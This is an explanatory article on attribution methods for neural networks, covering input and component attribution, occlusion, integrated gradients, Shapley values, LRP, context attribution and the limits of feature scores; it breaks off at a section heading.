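# Attribution to input features and attribution to internal components in neural networks

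## What is an attribution?

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides responsibility for one output of a neural network among chosen parts, relative to a stated point of comparison. Neural networks are the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI systems. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the (often billions of) adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody can read an explanation directly off the weights, so researchers use attribution for the narrower task of scoring each part's share in a particular output.

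The parts may lie in the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt. Work of this kind, input attribution, grew up in the field of explainable AI. They may also lie inside the network, and then the work is component attribution, a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the two communities use largely the same techniques and differ mainly in what they give credit to. (They also discuss data attribution, which credits training examples and so concerns how a network came to be the way it is.)

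### A network from outside and from inside

From the outside, a network is a function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). For an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and f(x) is one number per category. For a language model, x is a text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and f(x) is one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so a complete table of the pairs would describe it as well as the network does.

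*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) uses the example prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which has seven tokens: "Vern", "on", "Durs", "ley", "and", "Petunia", "Durs". A competent language model gives a high logit to "ley" as the next token, which is all we can observe without looking inside the model.

Internally, the network computes a sequence of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way from input to output. The smallest unit is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number. A layer is a set of units that compute at the same stage and pass their outputs to the next stage.

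Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer has two modules: an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of ordinary neurons. What connects the modules is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token position that runs through the whole network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel: every module takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

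stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because the rule applies at every layer, the final stream is the sum of the initial token representations and everything the modules have added. This is one reason people find it natural to divide credit among the parts of a transformer. However, these contributions are not independent, because what a late module adds depends on what earlier modules have put into the stream.

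An attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between token positions. For a given position, it computes weights over the available positions, mixes their contents in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The MLP applies the same transformation to each position separately.

Neurons are awkward units for explanation because one neuron is often active for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with learned features. A learned feature stands for some property, and is either a direction in the network's activations or an element of a dictionary that a second program has extracted from them. Davies and Khakzar mention one from a large language model that is strongly active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for images of it. Zhang and colleagues use the word "feature" for pixels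 and tokens, while Barez and colleagues use it for structures in the activations. Below, "input feature" always means one part of the input, and "learned feature" always means something inside the network.

A component is any part inside the network that might receive credit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole module or a learned feature. An edge is a connection through which one component's output affects another component, and it can also receive credit. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that someone claims carries out a particular behavior. For the Dursley prompt, Davies and Khakzar point to the induction circuit, which is roughly a small group of attention heads that together raise the logit of whatever token followed the current one earlier in the text.

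### The three choices behind a set of scores

Zhang and colleagues give a general definition of the attribution problem: given a network f and an input x, find a function that assigns each input feature, or each component, a score for the output f(x). Anyone who computes such scores has to specify three things, and a score means little until all three are known.

One is the output to explain. For the Dursley prompt, it could be the logit of "ley" or the gap between that logit and the logit of another continuation. A component that raises both logits by the same amount gets credit if the output is the logit of "ley" but none if it is the gap.

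Another is the set of parts that share the credit.

The last is the baseline, the reference input or activation against which one measures a contribution. In an invented lending model, the score is twice the applicant's income in thousands, plus terms for other features. For an applicant who earns 40, income contributes +80 against a baseline income of 0, but 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 against an average income of 50. The sign changes even though the model, the applicant and the output stay the same. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the applicant with someone who has no income, and the second with the typical applicant.

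Images and texts have no obvious zero, so researchers have to choose a baseline. An early method for images covered patches with grey squares. Components also need baselines, usually zero, the component's average over a set of reference inputs, or its value on another input. One reason to prefer the average to zero, reported by Davies and Khakzar, is that later parts of the network may depend on a component's typical value as a constant offset, so setting the component to zero disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study.

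We fix two of the choices for the Dursley prompt. The output is the logit of "ley", and the baseline is another seven-token text with no repeated name.

Suppose first that the parts are the tokens. The researcher replaces one token at a time with its counterpart from the reference text, runs the model and records how far the logit falls. This gives seven numbers, which the researcher can use to see which words mattered. We would expect large drops for the earlier "Durs", the "ley" after it and the final "Durs", because replacing any one of them removes the repetition.

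A researcher can apply the same method to attention heads to find which parts of the network mattered. They run the model on the reference text and store every head's output, then rerun the model on the intact Dursley prompt, replacing one head's output at a time with the stored one. A small model with twelve layers of twelve heads gives 144 numbers, and a few of them should stand out if the model relies on an induction circuit.

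Swapping one part at a time is the simplest procedure. Other methods use gradients or fit a simpler model, but they require the same three choices. The kind of attribution depends on what the method scores, not on whether it uses the network's interior. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common method, works backward through the weights and activations of every layer, but it is attribution to input features because its final scores are for pixels.

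### Function, algorithm and implementation

To ask what either list of numbers explains, we need a way to distinguish the things that could be explained. The usual way comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires an account of it at three levels (Marr, 1982). He introduced the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

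At the level of computational theory, the account describes what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what people expect from shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr points out that these conditions define addition. They hold regardless of how the numbers are written or how the machine computes the total.

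An account at the level of representation and algorithm describes how the computation is done. It gives a notation for the numbers and a procedure that works on that notation, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolbook rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. Roman numerals would need a different procedure, and even with the notation fixed there are often several possible procedures.

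The level of hardware implementation concerns the physical system that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying rule as the wires and transistors of the register. Marr also describes a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an account of one does not supply the others. Marr was therefore careful about which evidence bears on which level. He urged "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions about algorithms from recordings of nerve cells. He thought behavior was more directly informative, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under hard conditions. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first stereo vision algorithm as a theory of what the human brain does, mainly because of evidence from perceptual experiments.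 Such experiments can distinguish between rival algorithms only where the algorithms give different results.

A neural network's algorithm is the set of intermediate quantities it computes and the steps between them. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, similarly describes it as the states between input and output and the transitions that connect them. He takes an example from experiments by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema on networks that evaluate nested arithmetic. There are at least two ways to work out 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). The recursive strategy evaluates each bracket once it closes. The cumulative strategy goes from left to right, dropping the brackets and flipping plus and minus signs where necessary.

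| Step | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 2 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

Both arrive at −1, and both would agree on any other expression of this kind. They are one function and two algorithms. (That a 6 turns up in both middle rows is an accident of the numbers, and it does not turn up at the same moment. Just after reading the 3, a cumulative system has 6 as its running total, while a recursive one has −1 and is still storing the 5 for later.)

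Hupkes and colleagues made use of that moment. They trained secondary networks to predict, from the main network's activations after each symbol, the running value that each strategy implies. The cumulative strategy fitted better, which is evidence about an algorithm but not conclusive. Davies and Khakzar stress that such a test measures what an observer can predict from the activations, and the network may not use all of that information.

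### On which level do the two kinds of explanation belong?

Zednik sorts the tools of explainable AI by Marr's levels and places heatmaps, which color the pixels of an image by their scores, at the computational level. Heatmaps describe what the function does in more detail by showing which parts of the input the output depends on. Sometimes they also help explain why the network computes that function. Zednik retells the (probably apocryphal) story of a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to detect the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days. A heatmap would probably have revealed this by highlighting the clouds.

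Zednik puts the secondary networks of the arithmetic experiment on the algorithmic level, along with methods that identify units inside a network that detect a particular property. As an example of these methods, he cites a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units tied to trees, and when they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Such findings may also bear on where a computation happens, which is Marr's level of implementation. But Zednik takes "where" to mean physical hardware, so the question arises mainly when a few units correspond to identifiable parts of a specialized chip.

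Davies and Khakzar draw a similar distinction with terms from the history of psychology. They compare input attribution to behaviorism, which explained conduct by stimulus and response and left out mental states, and they compare mechanistic work to the "cognitive revolution" that displaced behaviorism. They divide mechanistic work into semantic interpretation, which asks what properties the activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which asks what operations the network performs on those representations. They place both on Marr's middle level. They note that without some interpretation, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially. The activations are then the representations and the full run of the network is the algorithm, but this explains nothing about the network. They still see a use for input attribution in fields such as medicine, where people need to know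 why a network gave a certain output.

Some researchers place mechanistic work at the implementation level instead of the middle, algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts artificial neurons, circuits and activation patching (the swap of stored activations in the Dursley example) under implementation. For the algorithmic level, it uses behavior such as systematic errors and similarity judgments, much as Marr did with human vision. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a review of methods from neuroscience, likewise finds that much interpretability research so far can count as work on implementation.

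Part of this disagreement is about words. The three-level scheme has no obvious place for an attention head. A head is not a piece of hardware, since the same network can run on different chips, and it is not yet a step in an algorithm, at least until someone can state what quantity it computes. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recounts that Marr and Poggio listed four levels in 1976, including one between algorithm and hardware "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". Heads, neurons and edges fit that level fairly well, but assigning them to it does not settle how much anyone can infer about the algorithm from their scores.

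Barez and colleagues write that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs, and they list "reveals algorithms" among the strengths of mechanistic methods. Yet if Zhang and colleagues are right that the two kinds of attribution apply much the same techniques to different parts of the network, it is unclear why scoring components would reveal more than scoring inputs. When two networks compute the same function by different algorithms, can scores on the input ever show which algorithm a given network runs, and can scores on its components?

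## How are pixels and tokens scored?

The token-by-token replacement on the Dursley prompt is an example of occlusion, which many papers call leave-one-out. If x∖i is the input with the baseline value in place of part i, then

occlusion score of part i = f(x) − f(x∖i)

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores as the benchmark for other methods because they directly measure the effect of a removal. They take a lot of computation, since the network has to run once on the intact input and once more for each part. Scoring every pixel in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,001 runs. Occlusion also misses redundancy. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, even though removing both would drop the output to 0.

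### Gradients and saturation

The gradient takes much less computation. Its entry for input i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training, computes the entries for all inputs in one backward pass after one forward pass. Researchers call a heatmap of the entries' magnitudes a saliency map.

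A gradient measures sensitivity and not contribution. In the invented lending model, the gradient for income is 2 for every applicant, rich or poor. Multiplying by the input gives something closer to a contribution:

gradient × input score = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the applicant who earns 40, gradient × input is 40 × 2 = 80, which is also the occlusion score against a baseline of 0. With that baseline, the two methods agree on every linear model. On a neural network, gradient × input is an extrapolation, because it assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same down to zero.

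Text needs one more step because a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each number. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) add up the absolute values or the squares of these entries to get the token's gradient score. For gradient × input, they multiply each entry by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products.

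Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a tiny network how gradients can go wrong. The network has one input and computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the baseline x = 0 the output is 0. It rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At the input x = 2 the output is therefore 1 and the gradient is 0. Both the gradient and gradient × input give the only input a score of 0, although it accounts for the entire rise from 0 to 1. This is saturation: the function has gone flat, and a small change no longer has any effect. Occlusion gives the correct score of 1 here, because it makes the full step back to the baseline.

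### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, collects gradients over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. All inputs move together along a straight line, with α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the saturated network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

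The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′). On each small step along the line from x′ to x, the output changes by the sum of each input's slope times the distance that input moves. The method assigns each term of that sum to its input, and the changes over all the steps add up to the full change in the output. In practice, a program adds up gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually get the total within 5% of the correct value, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is off, the user can add more points.

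The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even if the network uses them to recognize a black cat. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline, which don't correspond to any actual token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens and average embeddings as alternatives. It also mentions that the intermediate points on the line may not correspond to real words.

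### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the d parts of the input. The payoff v(S) is the network's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

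The formula describes switching the parts on one at a time in random order, starting from the baseline, and crediting each part with the change in the output when it comes on. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders, and the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. In the redundant example, where the output is the larger of two inputs that both equal 1, whichever input comes on first gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each input therefore scores 1/2, whereas occlusion gave both 0.

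An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible for more than about 20 parts. One way around this is to sample random orders. Another is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 as part of SHAP, their framework for Shapley-based explanation. It runs the network on many masked versions of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs:

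g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if absent. A mask that keeps k of the d parts has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one part counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the baseline, so the linear model must match the network at those two points. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all possible masks returns the exact Shapley values. A fit over fewer masks estimates them.

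A Shapley value also depends on how absent inputs are filled in. By default, KernelSHAP uses reference values, regardless of the values of the inputs that are present. Another method averages over the values the absent inputs tend to have, given the ones that are present. The two methods agree only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a lending model uses income and ignores the postcode, but rich people cluster in certain postcodes. With reference values, the postcode scores 0. With the conditional average, it can get credit, because knowing the postcode changes the expected income. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about this. Some object that the conditional average confuses association with causation, and others object that reference values create inputs that never occur in the data.

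LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also fits a linear model to masked inputs. For a prompt, it masks random tokens, runs the network on each variant, and fits the model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The fit is sparse, so most coefficients are zero, and the nonzero ones are the scores. The user chooses how to weight the variants, and the resulting scores are generally not Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the variants may all lie in a flat region of the function.

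According to Zhang and colleagues, Han and colleagues showed that LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and four other methods all approximate the network near the input with a simple model. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and in how they measure the error of the approximation.

### The axioms, and a case they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found it hard to test attribution methods by experiment. If removing the top-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the cause may be inaccurate scores, a flaw in the network, or the unnatural image that the removal produced.

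- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. In addition, a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its scores are a times the scores for f₁ plus b times the scores for f₂.

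The plain gradient violates completeness and sensitivity in the saturated network, and occlusion violates completeness in the example with redundant inputs. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfy all three axioms, and also implementation invariance, since both depend only on the function. They can still give different scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients uses the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which runs through the points (α, 3α). Since x₁ is smaller at every point after the baseline, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can change from their baseline values.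 If x₁ changes first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and then rises to 1 when x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order x₁ gets all the credit, so each input scores 1/2 on average.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

For example, let x₁ be a number of bicycle frames and x₂ a number of pairs of wheels, so that f is the number of bicycles one can build. Integrated gradients suits someone who wants to know which part is in short supply as both stocks grow in proportion. Here the frames are in short supply at every point, so they get all the credit. The Shapley value suits someone who wants to know what each stock adds when it arrives all at once. Neither stock is any use without the other, so they share the credit.

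Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other, because the axioms allow both. Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies all three axioms, and the Shapley value is the average over the paths that move one input at a time. Requiring equal treatment of interchangeable inputs does not settle the choice either. In the Shapley game, each input is only on or off, so the two inputs are interchangeable and must get equal scores. Integrated gradients also depends on the size of the inputs, and it must give interchangeable inputs equal scores only when their values are equal. Here the values are 1 and 3, so the scores can differ.

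### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score and passes it backward one layer at a time until it reaches the input. The amount that a neuron holds is its relevance. In the basic rule, neuron j splits its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

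Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total that j received. If a neuron with relevance 4 received 6 from one source and 2 from another, the sources get relevance 3 and 1. Most implementations add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU. Each layer passes on as much relevance as it received, so the input scores add up to the output, except for the share absorbed by biases, which are constants that neurons add.

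That leak can be serious. The saturated network computes 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the hidden neuron h is 0, so the constant 1 accounts for the entire output. Under the basic rule, the constant therefore receives all the relevance and x receives none.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by comparing a run on the input with a run on a baseline. Each step in the network gets a multiplier, which is the change in its output between the runs divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these along every route from an input feature to the network's output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the change in the feature. In the saturated network, x goes from 0 to 2 and 1 − x goes from 1 to −1, so the first multiplier is −1. The ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 1/2. The final subtraction has a multiplier of −1. The product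 of the three is 1/2, so x gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

After the baseline run, DeepLIFT needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it takes far less computation than integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe conditions under which the two methods give nearly the same scores, but attention, among other things, violates those conditions. Because LRP and DeepLIFT use activations from inside the network, they can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

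### Relevance propagation in language models

Transformers posed a problem for LRP because an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the token vectors it mixes, called values, and both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the weights as constants and send all the relevance to the values. This ignores how the weights were computed. On the Dursley prompt, such a rule can credit "ley" for what an induction head copies, but it gives the repeated "Durs" no credit for directing the head's attention to "ley".

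AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The half assigned to the attention weights passes back through softmax, which turns a head's raw scores into weights, to the tokens that determined those weights. Arras and colleagues showed that users can get both versions by changing a few operations in the network and then computing ordinary gradient × input. Either version takes one forward and one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning software already records, so LRP does not need a separate implementation for each architecture.

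Arras and colleagues measured accuracy on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, considering only sentences where the model chose correctly. The figures below are the fraction of sentences in which at least one of the two top-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit, another method that decomposes the logit, follows contributions back through the attention modules but not through the MLPs.

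| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On Llama, AttnLRP scores much higher than the other methods, and the plain gradient is barely better than chance. On GPT-2 the ranking changes, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Even AttnLRP put only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject in the Llama model. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so. This is plausible for most sentences, but where it is false, a faithful method would score lower.

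A study by You and colleagues ranked the methods differently, checking them against occlusion instead of grammar. On BERT models for sentiment classification, LRP with constant attention weights tracked the occlusion scores better than AttnLRP. They trace part of the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses a local slope and so can miss the effect of removing a token entirely. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the transformer versions of LRP have a different gap, in that they give no credit to token positions.

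Other researchers test scores by deleting tokens, in some cases with much larger models than Arras and colleagues used. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters. If the scores are accurate, replacing the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens with zeros should make the probability of the correct next token fall sharply, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. Such tests have a weakness when the size of a token's score determines how likely it is to be kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger scores on average then keeps more of the text, and may do well for that reason alone.

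### Crediting passages of the context

Many language models now answer from long documents or search results, and users mostly want to know which passage an answer came from. The parts scored are then sentences or documents, and the output is the probability of the response the model gave.

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common method that resembles LIME. As *SelfCite* (2025) describes it, the program removes random subsets of the sentences and measures how probable the original response is after each removal. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model. It then fits a linear model with LASSO, which pushes most coefficients to zero, and uses the coefficients as the scores. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same fit to single tokens, this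 can take fewer runs than there are sources because a response usually depends on only a few of them.

ContextCite typically runs the model 32 to 256 times for each response. *Tokengeist* (2026), a system for tracing sources through multi-turn conversations with AI agents, uses 64 runs, whereas its scorers based on attention weights need one. A high ContextCite score means that the response becomes less probable without the passage, while a high attention score means only that the model attended to the passage.

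Exact occlusion of every token in a long prompt is still impractical for most users, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens requires 100,000 extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that far fewer can suffice. With 99% probability, their algorithm estimates all the occlusion values to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of evaluations that grows as √log(1/ε) / ε. For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 evaluations, up to a constant factor, regardless of the prompt's length. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also computes derivatives. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

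The guarantee depends on a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions among many tokens have little effect on the output. It also depends on how one gradually removes a token. There is no agreed way to do this, and they do it by masking attention to the token bit by bit. On Llama-3.2-1B they found behavior consistent with stability, but they tested the algorithm only on a small retrieval task.

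*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two usual checks on the accuracy of passage scores. The first removes the top-ranked passages and measures how far the probability of the response falls. The second tests whether the scores predict the effects of many different removals. Both can give low results even when the scores are accurate. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the top-scoring sentences had a limited effect under every method it compared, because a model can often write a plausible version of the same text from memory.

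## What do input scores tell us about a model's behaviour?

People usually compute input scores to learn things such as whether a model relies on a cue it should ignore, or how its output would change if the input were slightly different. The scores have sometimes revealed faults that accuracy figures did not.

### What the scores have exposed

Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the words that integrated gradients scored highly were ones a person might also choose, like "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the word "charles" scored highly for yes/no. A first name shouldn't affect what kind of answer a question needs, so the network had probably picked up a coincidence in its training data. Replacing the name and running the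 network again would test this.

They also examined a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. Its input lists the molecule's atoms and describes each pair of atoms, including any bond between them. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms, which is odd because one would expect a chemistry model to take an atom's neighbors into account. They found the cause by inspecting the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically to the output. The scores alone could not have established this, because two atoms in a particular molecule might get the same score even if the network does distinguish between neighbors.

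One well-documented image classifier relied on a caption when classifying photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation to compare two accurate classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model that was not a neural network. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) On horse images, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a caption there naming their source, which had gone unnoticed in a dataset of 9,963 images. Cutting out the caption weakened the older model's decision considerably and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the caption onto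 a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from car to horse.

The deep network was also flawed because it used the padding around images to recognize aeroplanes. It only accepted square images, so a program padded the borders of the others, and on pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together. They again confirmed the problem with an edit, finding that a different kind of padding strongly affected the output.

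### What a score implies about nearby inputs

Many users draw conclusions directly from the scores without editing the input to check them. If income has a positive score, they assume that a higher income would help, and if a feature scores zero, they assume that the model is insensitive to it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear.

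"Complete" has the same meaning as before, except that the baseline may also be a set of inputs, whose average output then counts as the output at the baseline. A method is linear here if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

Four invented lending models show the problem. Each takes only income, in thousands, as input, and its output changes linearly between the values in the table. The applicant's income is 40 and the baseline income is 0.

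| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 35 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 (the applicant) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| **Score of income** | **80** | **80** | **80** | **0** |

Income scores 80 in models A, B and C, but a small raise would help the applicant under A, hurt them under B and make no difference under C. Model D behaves exactly as A does for incomes from 35 to 45, yet income scores 0. These results follow from completeness, because when only one feature matters, its score must equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, regardless of how the function behaves in between.

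In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behavior near the input and any score, and construct a model that has both. They leave the function as it is near the input and change it farther away until the output at the baseline gives the desired score. The model depends on a single feature, and linearity ensures that other features don't change that feature's score. So for any two behaviors near the input, there are two models that have one each and get the same scores.

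Now suppose a user looks at the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as income increases. Call the chance of a correct verdict on a rising model the specificity and the chance of a correct verdict on a falling model the sensitivity, each for the least favorable model of its kind. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 1/2 for both, which is as good as any rule based on the scores can do. Always answering "rising" gets 1 and 0, which also reaches the limit.

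The theorem has two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, as is usually true of a black image or a set of training examples. Second, the possible models must include every function that behaves as the user supposes near the input and consists of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the scores reveal the direction.

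The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes sensitive from insensitive models if the changes are small enough, while integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even for such small changes. Occlusion isn't complete either, but it fails just as badly on the four lending models, because with one relevant feature its score is the same difference between input and baseline.

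One objection is that this is a worst case, and that training may rarely produce anything like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies, one of which is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, under a condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

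Their other reply is an experiment on trained networks. They used five datasets of tables, such as credit applications and measurements of wines, and three of small images, with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two questions:

- **Recourse:** does increasing the feature raise the output more than decreasing it does? This is what a rejected applicant would want to know.
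- **Spurious features:** does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature? This matters if the feature is one the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

They then tried to predict the answers from the scores at 40 different cutoffs, using the signed score for recourse and its size for spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing. The image result may count less against the methods than it seems to, because the features were single pixels and a watermark covers many. The theorem extends to groups of features, but this experiment did not test them.

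### Tests with planted answers

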